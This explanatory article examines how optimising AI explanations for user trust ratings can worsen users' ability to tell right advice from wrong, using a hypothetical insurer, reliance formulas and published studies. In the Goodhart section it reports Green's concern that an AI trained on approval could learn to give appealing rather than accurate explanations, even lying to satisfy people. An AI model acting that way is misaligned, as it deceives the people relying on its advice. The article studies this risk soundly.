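# Optimising AI explanations for user trust instead of accurate reliance

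## What it means to optimise explanations for trust

Organisations use AI systems to advise people on decisions such as which insurance claims to investigate, which scans need a second look and which loans to grant. The advice often comes with an explanation, meaning anything shown with it to tell users why the system gave it or why it is right. Designers often choose among possible explanations by asking users to rate their trust in the system when shown each one. Optimising explanations for trust means choosing them, or training the software that produces them, to raise this rating. The rating can rise even when users get no better, or get worse, at telling good advice from bad.

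In a hypothetical case, an insurer runs a system that reads each claim and advises a claims handler to pay or investigate. The advice is right on 850 of every 1,000 claims. The team has two explanation designs. Design A lists the three details of the claim that moved the system's score most, with their weights. Design B is a fluent paragraph arguing for the advice. Handlers try both designs and rate their trust in each on a seven-point scale. B scores more than a point higher, so the team ships it. Auditors later review 1,000 claims handled with each design and work out the right decision for each claim.

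| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Right advice accepted (of 850) | 765 | 782 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 150) | 60 | 105 |
| Wrong final decisions (of 1,000) | 145 | 173 |

In every thousand claims, handlers using design B followed wrong advice 45 more times and rejected right advice 17 fewer times, so they made 28 more wrong decisions. If they had always followed the system's advice, they would have made fewer mistakes, 150 in total. The team could not have learned this from the trust survey, because none of its answers depended on whether the advice was right.

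Something close to this happened in a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, described in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022). Participants worked with two decision-support systems. They rated one as more helpful and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other.

### The terms

A decision-support system gives advice on a case, and a person makes the final decision. The insurer's system is an example, but a self-driving car is not, because it acts directly on its own output.

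Explanations take several forms. Weighted features mark the parts of the input that counted most. For example, a program that classifies film reviews might highlight words in the sentence "I like this movie". An explanation by similar cases might show the handler three old claims that had the same pattern of damage and proved fraudulent. A rule might read "investigate any claim above £5,000 in the first month of a policy". Prose explanations, like design B, give the reason in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before giving its answer. Some systems instead show supporting facts. In an example from Schuff and colleagues, a program states the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, then shows one sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another giving the Kalahari's size.

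Trust is the user's attitude towards the system. A claims handler who ticks "strongly agree" next to "I can count on this system" has high trust. Reliance is the user's behaviour, meaning whether the handler follows the system's advice on a given claim. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, such as paying a fraudulent claim because the system advised payment. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, such as paying a fraudulent claim when the system advised an investigation.

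Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice because one can tell them apart. This ability matters because a handler who accepts everything makes only 150 mistakes in 1,000 but cannot catch any of them. Discrimination is the rate at which a user accepts right advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice. It is zero for that handler. In the invented case, it is 50 percentage points with design A and 22 with design B.

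A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the system's output. If the insurer's model flagged a claim because of the customer's postcode, but the explanation on the screen cites the size of the repair bill, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible. Schuff and colleagues separate faithfulness from plausibility with a thought experiment in which a faithful, convincing explanation keeps its wording while the system behind it is replaced by one that reaches its decisions differently. Users find the explanation as convincing as before, but it is now a false account of the system. A persuasive explanation, one that makes users more likely to accept the advice whether or not the advice is right, can therefore be faithful or unfaithful. Even a faithful explanation doesn't settle whether users should accept the advice, since the system can still be wrong about the claim.

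### Appropriate reliance, not maximum trust

Engineers working on autopilots, ships and factory controls met this problem well before machine-learning models came with explanations. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation*, opening with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In contrast, some paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See use the established terms "misuse" and "disuse" for these failures, which correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance.

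Lee and See define trust as an attitude. It is a person's expectation that some agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with the other things that shape behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour. A trust questionnaire therefore measures an attitude that is at least two steps away from what the user does.

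Two further ideas from the review apply directly to explanations. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's real capability, and resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the insurer's system is right on 95% of windscreen claims and 60% of water-damage claims, and a handler trusts it equally on both. The handler's trust may match the system's average accuracy well but be useless for deciding which advice to check. A single trust score can't show whether trust differs between the two types of claim.

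The first design recommendation in Lee and See is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." The studies they collected support this by showing that presentation alone, even in irrelevant details, can easily raise or lower trust. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on things like response speed, a listed postal address and photographs of the organisation. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Pilots became more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. This evidence is old and mostly concerns websites and cockpit aids, so we can infer little from it about how strongly a modern machine-written explanation would affect trust.

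Lee and See argue for appropriate trust rather than suspicion, pointing out that it can help a person and a machine perform better together than either would alone. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

### Why teams measure trust anyway

People don't benefit from a system they won't use. Some operators rejected the controllers that the paper mills had paid for, and people can reject explanations too. Schuff and colleagues warn that in practice people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it improves their decisions. A low trust score can be a sign of real trouble, so ignoring it would also be a mistake.

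Trust is also easy to measure. A team can ask users a few questions at the end of a demonstration and have its answer that afternoon. Reliance is harder to measure, and the insurer needed an audit to do it. A test of reliance needs cases with known right answers, enough wrong advice among them to see how users handle it, and users who make actual decisions.

Research on explainable AI has encouraged teams to optimise explanations for trust. The US defence research agency DARPA started a large programme on explainable AI in 2016, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) identifies user trust as its central objective. The paper describes that objective in some places as promoting trust and in others as calibrating it. Both aims call for more trust when users underrate a system, but when users overrate it, calibration means that trust should fall, and a team with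 a target of raising trust would record that correct result as a failure.

### Goodhart's law and the explanation function

When a team picks designs by their trust scores, it uses trust as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what it wants, which here is better decisions. The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to steer by intermediate targets, usually some measure of the money supply. Each country chose the measure that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart tells this story in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia entry. He concedes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened some of the relationships anyway, but he found it remarkable that the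 worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart presented what became Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, lists *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the first reference to the law. In its original form, the law holds that any steady pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on a limited set of observations. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern examined the audit of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written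 about accountability in 1996.

The encyclopedia entry gives two reasons why the law holds so widely, and both apply to explanations. First, people change their behaviour to meet a target. Software trained on approval similarly shifts towards whatever earns approval, even if nobody intends it to. Second, the authorities who set the target also want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. For example, a product manager whose yearly goal is a trust score has little reason to ask how the score went up.

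Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that machine learning is especially exposed to Goodhart's law because training a model means optimising a measure. They cite Green's concern about "Goodharting" the explanation function, which they paraphrase as an algorithm learning to produce appealing answers instead of accurate ones.

In a passage on transparency in *Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Green (2018) suggests that AI systems might keep a record of their "thoughts" and explain them in plain language when someone asks. But Green warns that training might teach a system to give "answers that humans like, rather than accurate answers", and that it might learn to lie to satisfy us. Green credits the idea to a meeting in San Francisco on 24 May 2018 of a working group of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society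 body.

This evidence is thin. Green reports no experiment and only observes that people often prefer falsehoods, citing fake news and a verse of the New Testament. The remark is also narrower than the paraphrase suggests, because the "answers" in Green's passage are a system's explanations of why it did something. The immediate worry is therefore that explanations will stop being faithful. The insurer's problem can arise even if every sentence of design B accurately reports what influenced the model, since a well-written paragraph could still lead handlers to accept more bad advice.

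### Three claims to keep apart

Users can come to trust an AI more without getting better at judging when to rely on it. An experiment has to measure both trust and reliance in the same people to show this. Afroogh and colleagues cite studies of language models in which explanations made users rely more on both correct and incorrect responses. A team could easily mistake that increase for an improvement.

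A stronger claim is that an explanation can raise trust while making reliance worse, so that users would have been better off with a different explanation or none. To support this claim, a test must include wrong advice and show that the explanation makes users less able to identify it. A test in which the system is always right cannot detect this harm, because every extra acceptance counts as an improvement.

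Comparing two designs cannot prove that choosing explanations by trust makes worse reliance more likely, because that claim is about the method of selection. The claim would be false if the explanations people trusted most were usually those that helped them most, in which case the insurer was merely unlucky. The effect of selection should also depend on how strongly a team optimises for trust. Choosing the better-liked of two designs is fairly weak optimisation, whereas training a language model on thousands of user ratings gives it many chances to find wording that raises trust without helping anyone judge the advice.

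## Setting the target: scoring reliance case by case

When a decision has two options, such as paying a claim or investigating it, three rates determine the accuracy of the final decisions: how often the AI's advice is right (p), how often users accept right advice (a), and how often they accept wrong advice (b). A team can measure all three on cases with known right answers.

### The accuracy formula

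A final decision is right when the user accepts right advice, which happens in a share pa of all cases. It is also right when the user rejects wrong advice, since with two options only the right one is then left. That happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − b). So:

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

With three or more options, a user can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

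An explanation that changes the two acceptance rates by Δa and Δb changes accuracy by pΔa − (1 − p)Δb. Suppose the insurer runs a new trial with three groups of claims handlers. The first sees only the advice. The second also sees the explanation that scored highest for trust (the trusted design), and the third sees the advice with an explanation meant to expose the system's mistakes (the discriminating design).

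| | No explanation | Trusted design | Discriminating design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (a) | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong advice accepted (b) | 45% | 85% | 30% |
| Discrimination (a − b) | 30 points | 5 points | 55 points |
| All advice accepted, p = 0.8 | 69% | 89% | 74% |
| Accuracy, p = 0.8 | 71% | 75% | 82% |
| Accuracy, p = 0.6 | 67% | 60% | 79% |

At p = 0.8, handlers with the trusted design gain 12 points of accuracy by accepting more right advice (0.8 × 0.15) and lose 8 by accepting more wrong advice (0.2 × 0.40). They are 4 points more accurate than the group with no explanation, although they have almost stopped telling good advice from bad. At p = 0.6, the same change in behaviour gains 9 points and loses 16. The trusted design lowers accuracy when p is below the break-even point of 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73.

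A rise in accuracy doesn't show that people rely on the AI appropriately, because if the AI is good enough, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will tend to raise accuracy.

This may have happened in an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), who asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Some participants also saw highlighted words as an explanation, and for one group the highlighting was random. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that genuine highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 13) compared with showing the AI's prediction alone, while random highlights raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The ranges overlap, so genuine highlights may have added little beyond what random ones did. Random highlights can't help anyone judge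 a review, so they probably raised accuracy by leading people to follow a good AI more often. Consistent with this, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lai and Tan's conditions ranked in the same order for accuracy as for acceptance of the AI's advice.

### Costs, and beating the AI alone

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally. In every 100 cases at p = 0.8, handlers with the trusted design reject right advice 12 fewer times and accept wrong advice 8 more times than handlers with no explanation. The trusted design is therefore worse than no explanation if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

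A handler can pay a fraudulent claim by accepting wrong advice to pay or by rejecting right advice to investigate, and the insurer loses the same money either way. Where the cost depends on the final decision like this, the team should work out p, a and b separately for "pay" advice and "investigate" advice when applying the ratio.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) suggest weighting the errors differently, using the F-score from machine learning. This score combines the share of accepted advice that is right with the share of right advice that users accept. With equal weights, the trusted design scores 0.85 and no explanation scores 0.81. With F0.5, which puts more weight on avoiding wrong advice, the trusted design scores 0.83 and no explanation scores 0.84. An insurer that knows its costs has less use for F-scores, because it can put those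 costs directly into the calculation.

Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that, when the AI is right more than half the time, a user who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate can't expect to beat it. If that rate is r and the AI's accuracy is p, the user's expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r, which rises with r and reaches p when the user accepts everything. A user who can't tell right advice from wrong should therefore accept all of it, but then the handler adds no accuracy and the insurer could use the AI alone.

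To beat the AI, the user must correct more mistakes than they introduce, which means (1 − p)(1 − b) > p(1 − a). Equivalently, the rate at which they reject wrong advice, divided by the rate at which they reject right advice, must exceed p/(1 − p). That threshold is 4 at p = 0.8 and 19 at p = 0.95. The ratio is 2.2 for handlers with no explanation, 1.5 for those with the trusted design, and about 4.7 for those with the discriminating design. Handlers with the discriminating design therefore beat the system alone as long as it is right less than about 82% of the time.

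Once p passes about 0.92, the trusted design gives more accurate decisions than the discriminating one, because there are so few mistakes left to catch. Decisions under both designs are then much less accurate than the system alone. A team with a very accurate system should ask why a person is making the decision at all. There may be good reasons, such as legal responsibility, but a person won't improve accuracy unless they can tell the system's correct answers from its mistakes extremely well.

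These calculations hold a and b fixed while p varies, but with real users a and b may change as p does. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people tended to over-rely on highly skilled AI and under-rely on less skilled AI. The formula still holds, but a team can't assume that rates measured with one model will apply to the next.

### Ability and willingness

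The same two rates appear in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to advice, treating *a* as the hit rate and *b* as the false-alarm rate. The theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their general willingness to accept advice.

In the standard version, ability is d′ = z(a) − z(b), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Willingness is c = −½[z(a) + z(b)], and a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. Handlers with no explanation have a d′ of 0.80 and a c of −0.27. The trusted design cuts d′ to 0.25 and moves c to −1.16, so it mainly makes handlers more willing to accept. The discriminating design nearly doubles d′, to 1.56, and barely changes c.

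A strong leaning towards acceptance isn't always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* points out that taking more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt it when the person is more accurate. A neutral leaning is best when the two are about equally accurate.

### Asking for a decision before the advice

The rates a and b count advice as accepted even when it may have changed nothing. If a handler was going to pay a claim anyway and the system also advises payment, the payment counts as accepted advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking users for a decision both before and after they see the advice.

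The first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and sets out three ways of labelling these combinations. The first, which it calls the traditional view, uses only the advice and the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues count only the four combinations in which the first decision was right and the advice wrong, or the reverse. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) label all eight by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental.

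| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
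| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

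A handler who drops a wrong first decision to follow correct advice has thus shown either "appropriate reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the paper. Anyone comparing published over-reliance figures should first check how each paper defines the term.

Schemmer and colleagues build two measures from the combinations they count:

- Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right, and gives the share in which the user switched to the right answer.
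- Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong, and gives the share in which the user kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. Of the 22 studies in the review, 10 used relative AI reliance and 9 used relative self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same approach to study how systematic errors in the advice affect reliance.

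Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures in an online experiment with 200 people, again on fake hotel reviews. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with a model's advice. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw the words that had most influenced the model.

Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% without the explanation to 38.9% with it, a borderline statistically significant result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanation helped people accept right advice without making them accept more wrong advice. They may be right, but the result doesn't rule out a real drop in self-reliance.

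They also take the 71.9% as a sign that people without explanations could recognise wrong advice, but their figures suggest otherwise. These participants switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their own answers and hardly distinguished good advice from bad. In the explanation group, the switching rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, which widened the gap from about 1.5 points to about 8. This wider gap is a better argument for the explanation than either measure gives alone. The two measures should be read together, because a user who never changes their mind scores a perfect 1 on self-reliance.

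The explanation had no detectable effect on trust, which averaged 4.45 out of 7 without it and 4.40 with it. But participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they were more likely to switch to the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers didn't assign people to levels of trust, so this is a correlation.

Asking people for a first decision changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may anchor on their first answer, which could explain why so few switched. In many real jobs the advice is on the screen from the start, so Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study decisions made with the advice already visible. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which asked for a first decision, so most of this evidence comes from a setting that many users will never be in.

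### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

With the trusted design at p = 0.8, handlers make 25 mistakes in every 100 cases. Of these, 17 come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. But handlers would make only 20 mistakes if they accepted all the advice, which looks like under-reliance. Guo and colleagues noticed this contradiction in published studies and tried to resolve it with their 2024 framework.

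Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by hindsight. Suppose a handler who is right 60% of the time on some type of claim follows a system that is right 90% of the time, and the system turns out to be wrong. Case-by-case scoring counts this as over-reliance, even though following the system was the sensible choice given what the handler knew. They therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own first answer and the AI's advice, and picks whichever answer is more likely to turn out well.

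The framework defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements between person and AI in which the final decision goes with the AI. It then compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
- The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker.
- The constrained benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real users did, but on the best-chosen cases.
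- The observed score is what the real users achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the observed score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance from baseline to benchmark to get the share of the possible improvement that users missed.

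A simplified version can be applied to the insurer's numbers by using all cases instead of disagreements and assuming that a perfect judge could spot all wrong advice. With the trusted design, handlers accept 89 pieces of advice in 100. A perfect judge forced to accept 89 would accept all 80 right ones and 9 wrong ones, and get 91 decisions right. So 9 of the handlers' 25 mistakes come from accepting too often, and the other 16 from misjudging which advice to accept.

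This division changes what a team should do next. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice, and adding explanations didn't improve their results. The researchers suspected over-reliance, since explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this accounted for very little of their lost performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, and people needed help to see which answers were doubtful.

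Fogliato and colleagues (2021) studied how people predict re-arrest with help from an AI. Some people made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. The study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, differences that the accuracy comparison didn't show.

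The method's weak point is its benchmark, the performance of an ideal decision-maker. When every case is a different piece of text, the ideal decision-maker can in effect memorise the answers, which sets the benchmark too high and inflates the losses. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark for their main results, then checked them against one that groups similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. Even so, the size of a discrimination loss depends partly on how the analyst estimates ideal performance.

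### What an explanation could add

The 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues takes the same approach to explanations. It first shows that most explanations can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who has both the case and the AI's output, because the explanations are calculated from those two things and add no information. Such explanations can help only because real people don't get all the useful information out of a case by themselves.

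From this they derive three quantities that a team can estimate:

- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker does with the details of each case than with only the overall odds. If this is small, no explanation can help much.
- The human-complementary value is how much the details could add to what people's unaided decisions already capture.
- The behavioural value is the change in real people's performance when they get the explanation, which takes a randomised experiment to measure.

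Jessica Hullman, one of the three authors, recommends in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that developers check them in this order and run the experiment only if the first two are high. The insurer could do much of this with old claims and a sample of handlers' unaided decisions.

The approach explains some disappointing results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a task in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points and contained almost no information that people's own decisions had missed, since people can already tell whether a book review is positive. There was much more to gain in detecting fake hotel reviews, which people do little better than chance.

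All of this assumes that the team has scored the right outcome. In a comment on Hullman's post, a reader imagines a system that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol anyway out of indignation. The formula would count this as rejecting correct advice, even though she may have decided well by her own values. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. The problem is milder for insurance claims, but an explanation could still reveal that the system relied on something the insurer doesn't want to use, such as a customer's postcode.

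### Where the measures disagree

Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy alone reveals little about how users rely on an AI. In their hypothetical case, an AI is right 70% of the time and two explanations each raise users' accuracy from 50% to 60%. Users given one explanation accept 30% of the AI's advice, all of it right, while users given the other accept 90%, including all the wrong advice.

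To tell such cases apart they propose a quality score, Q. It runs from 0, the worst accuracy possible for a given rate of acceptance, to 1, the best possible. For the insurer at p = 0.8, it can be set beside the other measures:

| | No explanation | Trusted design | Discriminating design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 75% | 82% |
| Discrimination (a − b) | 30 points | 5 points | 55 points |
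| Quality of reliance (Q) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Lost by accepting too often or too rarely | 11 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| Lost by accepting the wrong cases | 18 points | 16 points | 12 points |

The discriminating design scores best on every row. The trusted design is better than no explanation on accuracy and both kinds of loss, but much worse on discrimination and Q. The bottom row is surprising because handlers with the trusted design can barely tell right advice from wrong, yet they lose less by accepting the wrong cases. This happens because they accept nearly everything, which leaves few rejections to misplace. Someone who accepts all advice has no discrimination loss, in this version or in the full framework, so a low loss doesn't prove that users can discriminate.

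Q is also flawed because it depends on the AI's accuracy, which undermines comparisons across studies. Schoeffer and colleagues say that accuracy doesn't influence Q, but their formula includes it, and the score for accepting advice at random changes with it. Someone who accepts 89% of advice at random gets a Q of 0.20 when the AI is right 80% of the time and 0.40 when it is right 60% of the time. The trusted design's 0.27 is therefore only a little better than chance.

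The term "over-reliance" is also confusing. Schoeffer and colleagues use it when the share of advice people accept exceeds the share that is right. By that definition, handlers with no explanation under-rely at p = 0.8 because they accept 69% of the advice, even though they accept 45% of the wrong advice. Handlers with the discriminating design also under-rely, accepting 74% of the advice.

Even a − b and d′ can rank groups of users differently. Users who accept 99% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice have an a − b of only 9 points, but their d′ is about 1.04, higher than the 0.80 of handlers with no explanation. They reject little advice, but most of what they reject is wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on p and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

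The simplest safeguard for a buyer or auditor is to ask for p, a and b, split by type of advice where errors have different consequences. Those three numbers are enough to calculate every figure in the last table, but a team that wants relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance must also collect users' first decisions, perhaps from a separate group so that the main test still resembles the real job.

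## Choosing measures: what trust ratings, preferences and agreement rates miss

Measuring p, a and b requires cases with known right answers, so many teams use easier proxies. They hand out a trust questionnaire, ask which design people prefer, or count how often users follow the advice. Each proxy measures something real, but it can rise while decisions stay the same or get worse.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can rise without better decisions |
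|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Users' general attitude to the system | Users come to trust its wrong advice as much as its right advice |
| Satisfaction or preference | Whether people like an explanation or find it clear | A clear argument for wrong advice is still clear |
| Confidence | How sure users feel about their decisions | Users feel surer of their mistakes too |
| Agreement with the AI | How often the final decision matches the advice | Users follow more wrong advice |
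| Switching to the AI's answer | How often the advice changes people's minds | Users drop right answers as well as wrong ones |
| Predicting the AI's output | Whether users understand how the system behaves | Users foresee the output but can't tell if it is right |

### Trust questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced the questionnaire that researchers most often use to measure trust in automation. It began as a report for the US Air Force and became a journal article in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems* describes the purpose as helping researchers understand how trust relates to the use of a system. A team that treats a high score as success is assuming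 it already knows how the two are related.

The questionnaire also has technical faults. According to an expert review in George Mason University's database of scales, the questionnaire's developers tested single words, but the final version uses whole statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested those. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the questionnaire skews towards positive ratings, so a high average means little on its own. The skew matters less when a team compares two designs using the same questionnaire.

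A more serious fault for explanations is that researchers usually reverse the scores for distrust and add them to the scores for trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes a statistical analysis by Spain and colleagues (2008) that found trust and distrust to be separate, though related. A claims handler who has learned that the insurer's system is poor at water damage might agree both that she can trust it and that she is wary of it. Her wariness lowers the total, even though it makes her check the doubtful claims.

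In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues adapted earlier questionnaires for explainable AI, drawing on Jian's for their trust scale. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) objects that a scale alone can't measure the effect of adding an explanation. Measuring that effect requires comparing people who see the explanation with people who don't. Stumpf, Teso and Daly add in *Explainability in Focus* (2025), a research seminar report, that the Hoffman questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust.

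Better wording could fix some of this, but users would still be giving one set of answers about the whole system.

### The meal-fat experiment

The best-known study comparing trust ratings with decisions is *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). It asked people to look at 24 photographs of meals and judge whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. Most people also saw answers from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Of the 102 people whose data were kept, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's answers and 65 also saw explanations.

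Those 65 people saw two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. Rule-like explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised as the main nutrients and stated whether they came to the required percentage of fat. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of meals the AI had classed as similar. In one case the AI had misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photographs could see the mistake.

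| | Rule-like | Example-based |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Users right when the advice was right | 81% | 78% |
| Users right when the advice was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Discrimination | 29 points | 41 points |

The last row follows from the two above it, since there were only two possible answers. When asked to choose, 65% of people said they trusted the AI with rule-like explanations more, 68% found it more helpful and 63% preferred it. A team that used any of these measures to pick a design would have picked the rule-like explanations, which left users worse at catching mistakes.

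The team would not have spotted the problem from overall accuracy either. It did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, because three-quarters of the advice was right and people handled right advice about equally well with both. Schuff and colleagues' summary that people performed significantly better with the system they trusted less therefore holds only for wrong advice. If people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates from an AI that was right 60% of the time, their accuracy would be about 72% with examples and 68% with rules.

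In another comparison, people who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw only its answers (3.56 against 3.17) and were also more accurate (74% against 68%). The 74% was still no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Higher trust therefore doesn't always mean worse decisions, but a team that looks only at trust ratings can't tell whether decisions have improved or worsened.

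Buçinca and colleagues ran a second experiment on another popular proxy, how well people can predict the AI's output. They told 183 new participants the true fat content of each meal, showed them the explanations and asked what the AI would decide. Participants were right 64% of the time, whether the explanations used examples or rules. When the explanations contained errors, they scored 40% with examples and 41% with rules. The prediction test therefore did not reveal the 15-point gap on wrong advice found in the decision study.

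The preferences also reversed in the prediction task, where people trusted the example-based AI more (3.55 against 3.40) and 62% said they would rather work with it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had to study the explanations to predict the AI, whereas people making decisions could skim them. They then asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the examples, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations. A product team that watches users talk through a prototype could therefore record the opposite preference from the one users will have at work.

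The study was small and used a simulated AI and online workers who had little at stake. Each person saw only about three wrong answers with each kind of explanation. The researchers repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the findings are less likely to be due to chance. The study establishes that trust and error-catching can diverge, but a team can't use it to estimate how often they do.

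### Explanations that promote

Researchers studying recommender systems, which suggest things like books and films, had raised the same problem 15 years earlier. In *Explaining Recommendations*, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney (2005) distinguished between promotion, where an explanation aims to get the user to take the item, and what they called satisfaction, where it aims to help the user judge whether they will like it.

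One test had people rate a book after seeing only the explanation for recommending it, then rate it again after learning about the book itself. If the explanation is informative, the two ratings should match. A chart of how readers with similar tastes had rated the book led people to overrate it at first. Their first ratings were more accurate when the explanation was based on the book's content or on their own earlier ratings.

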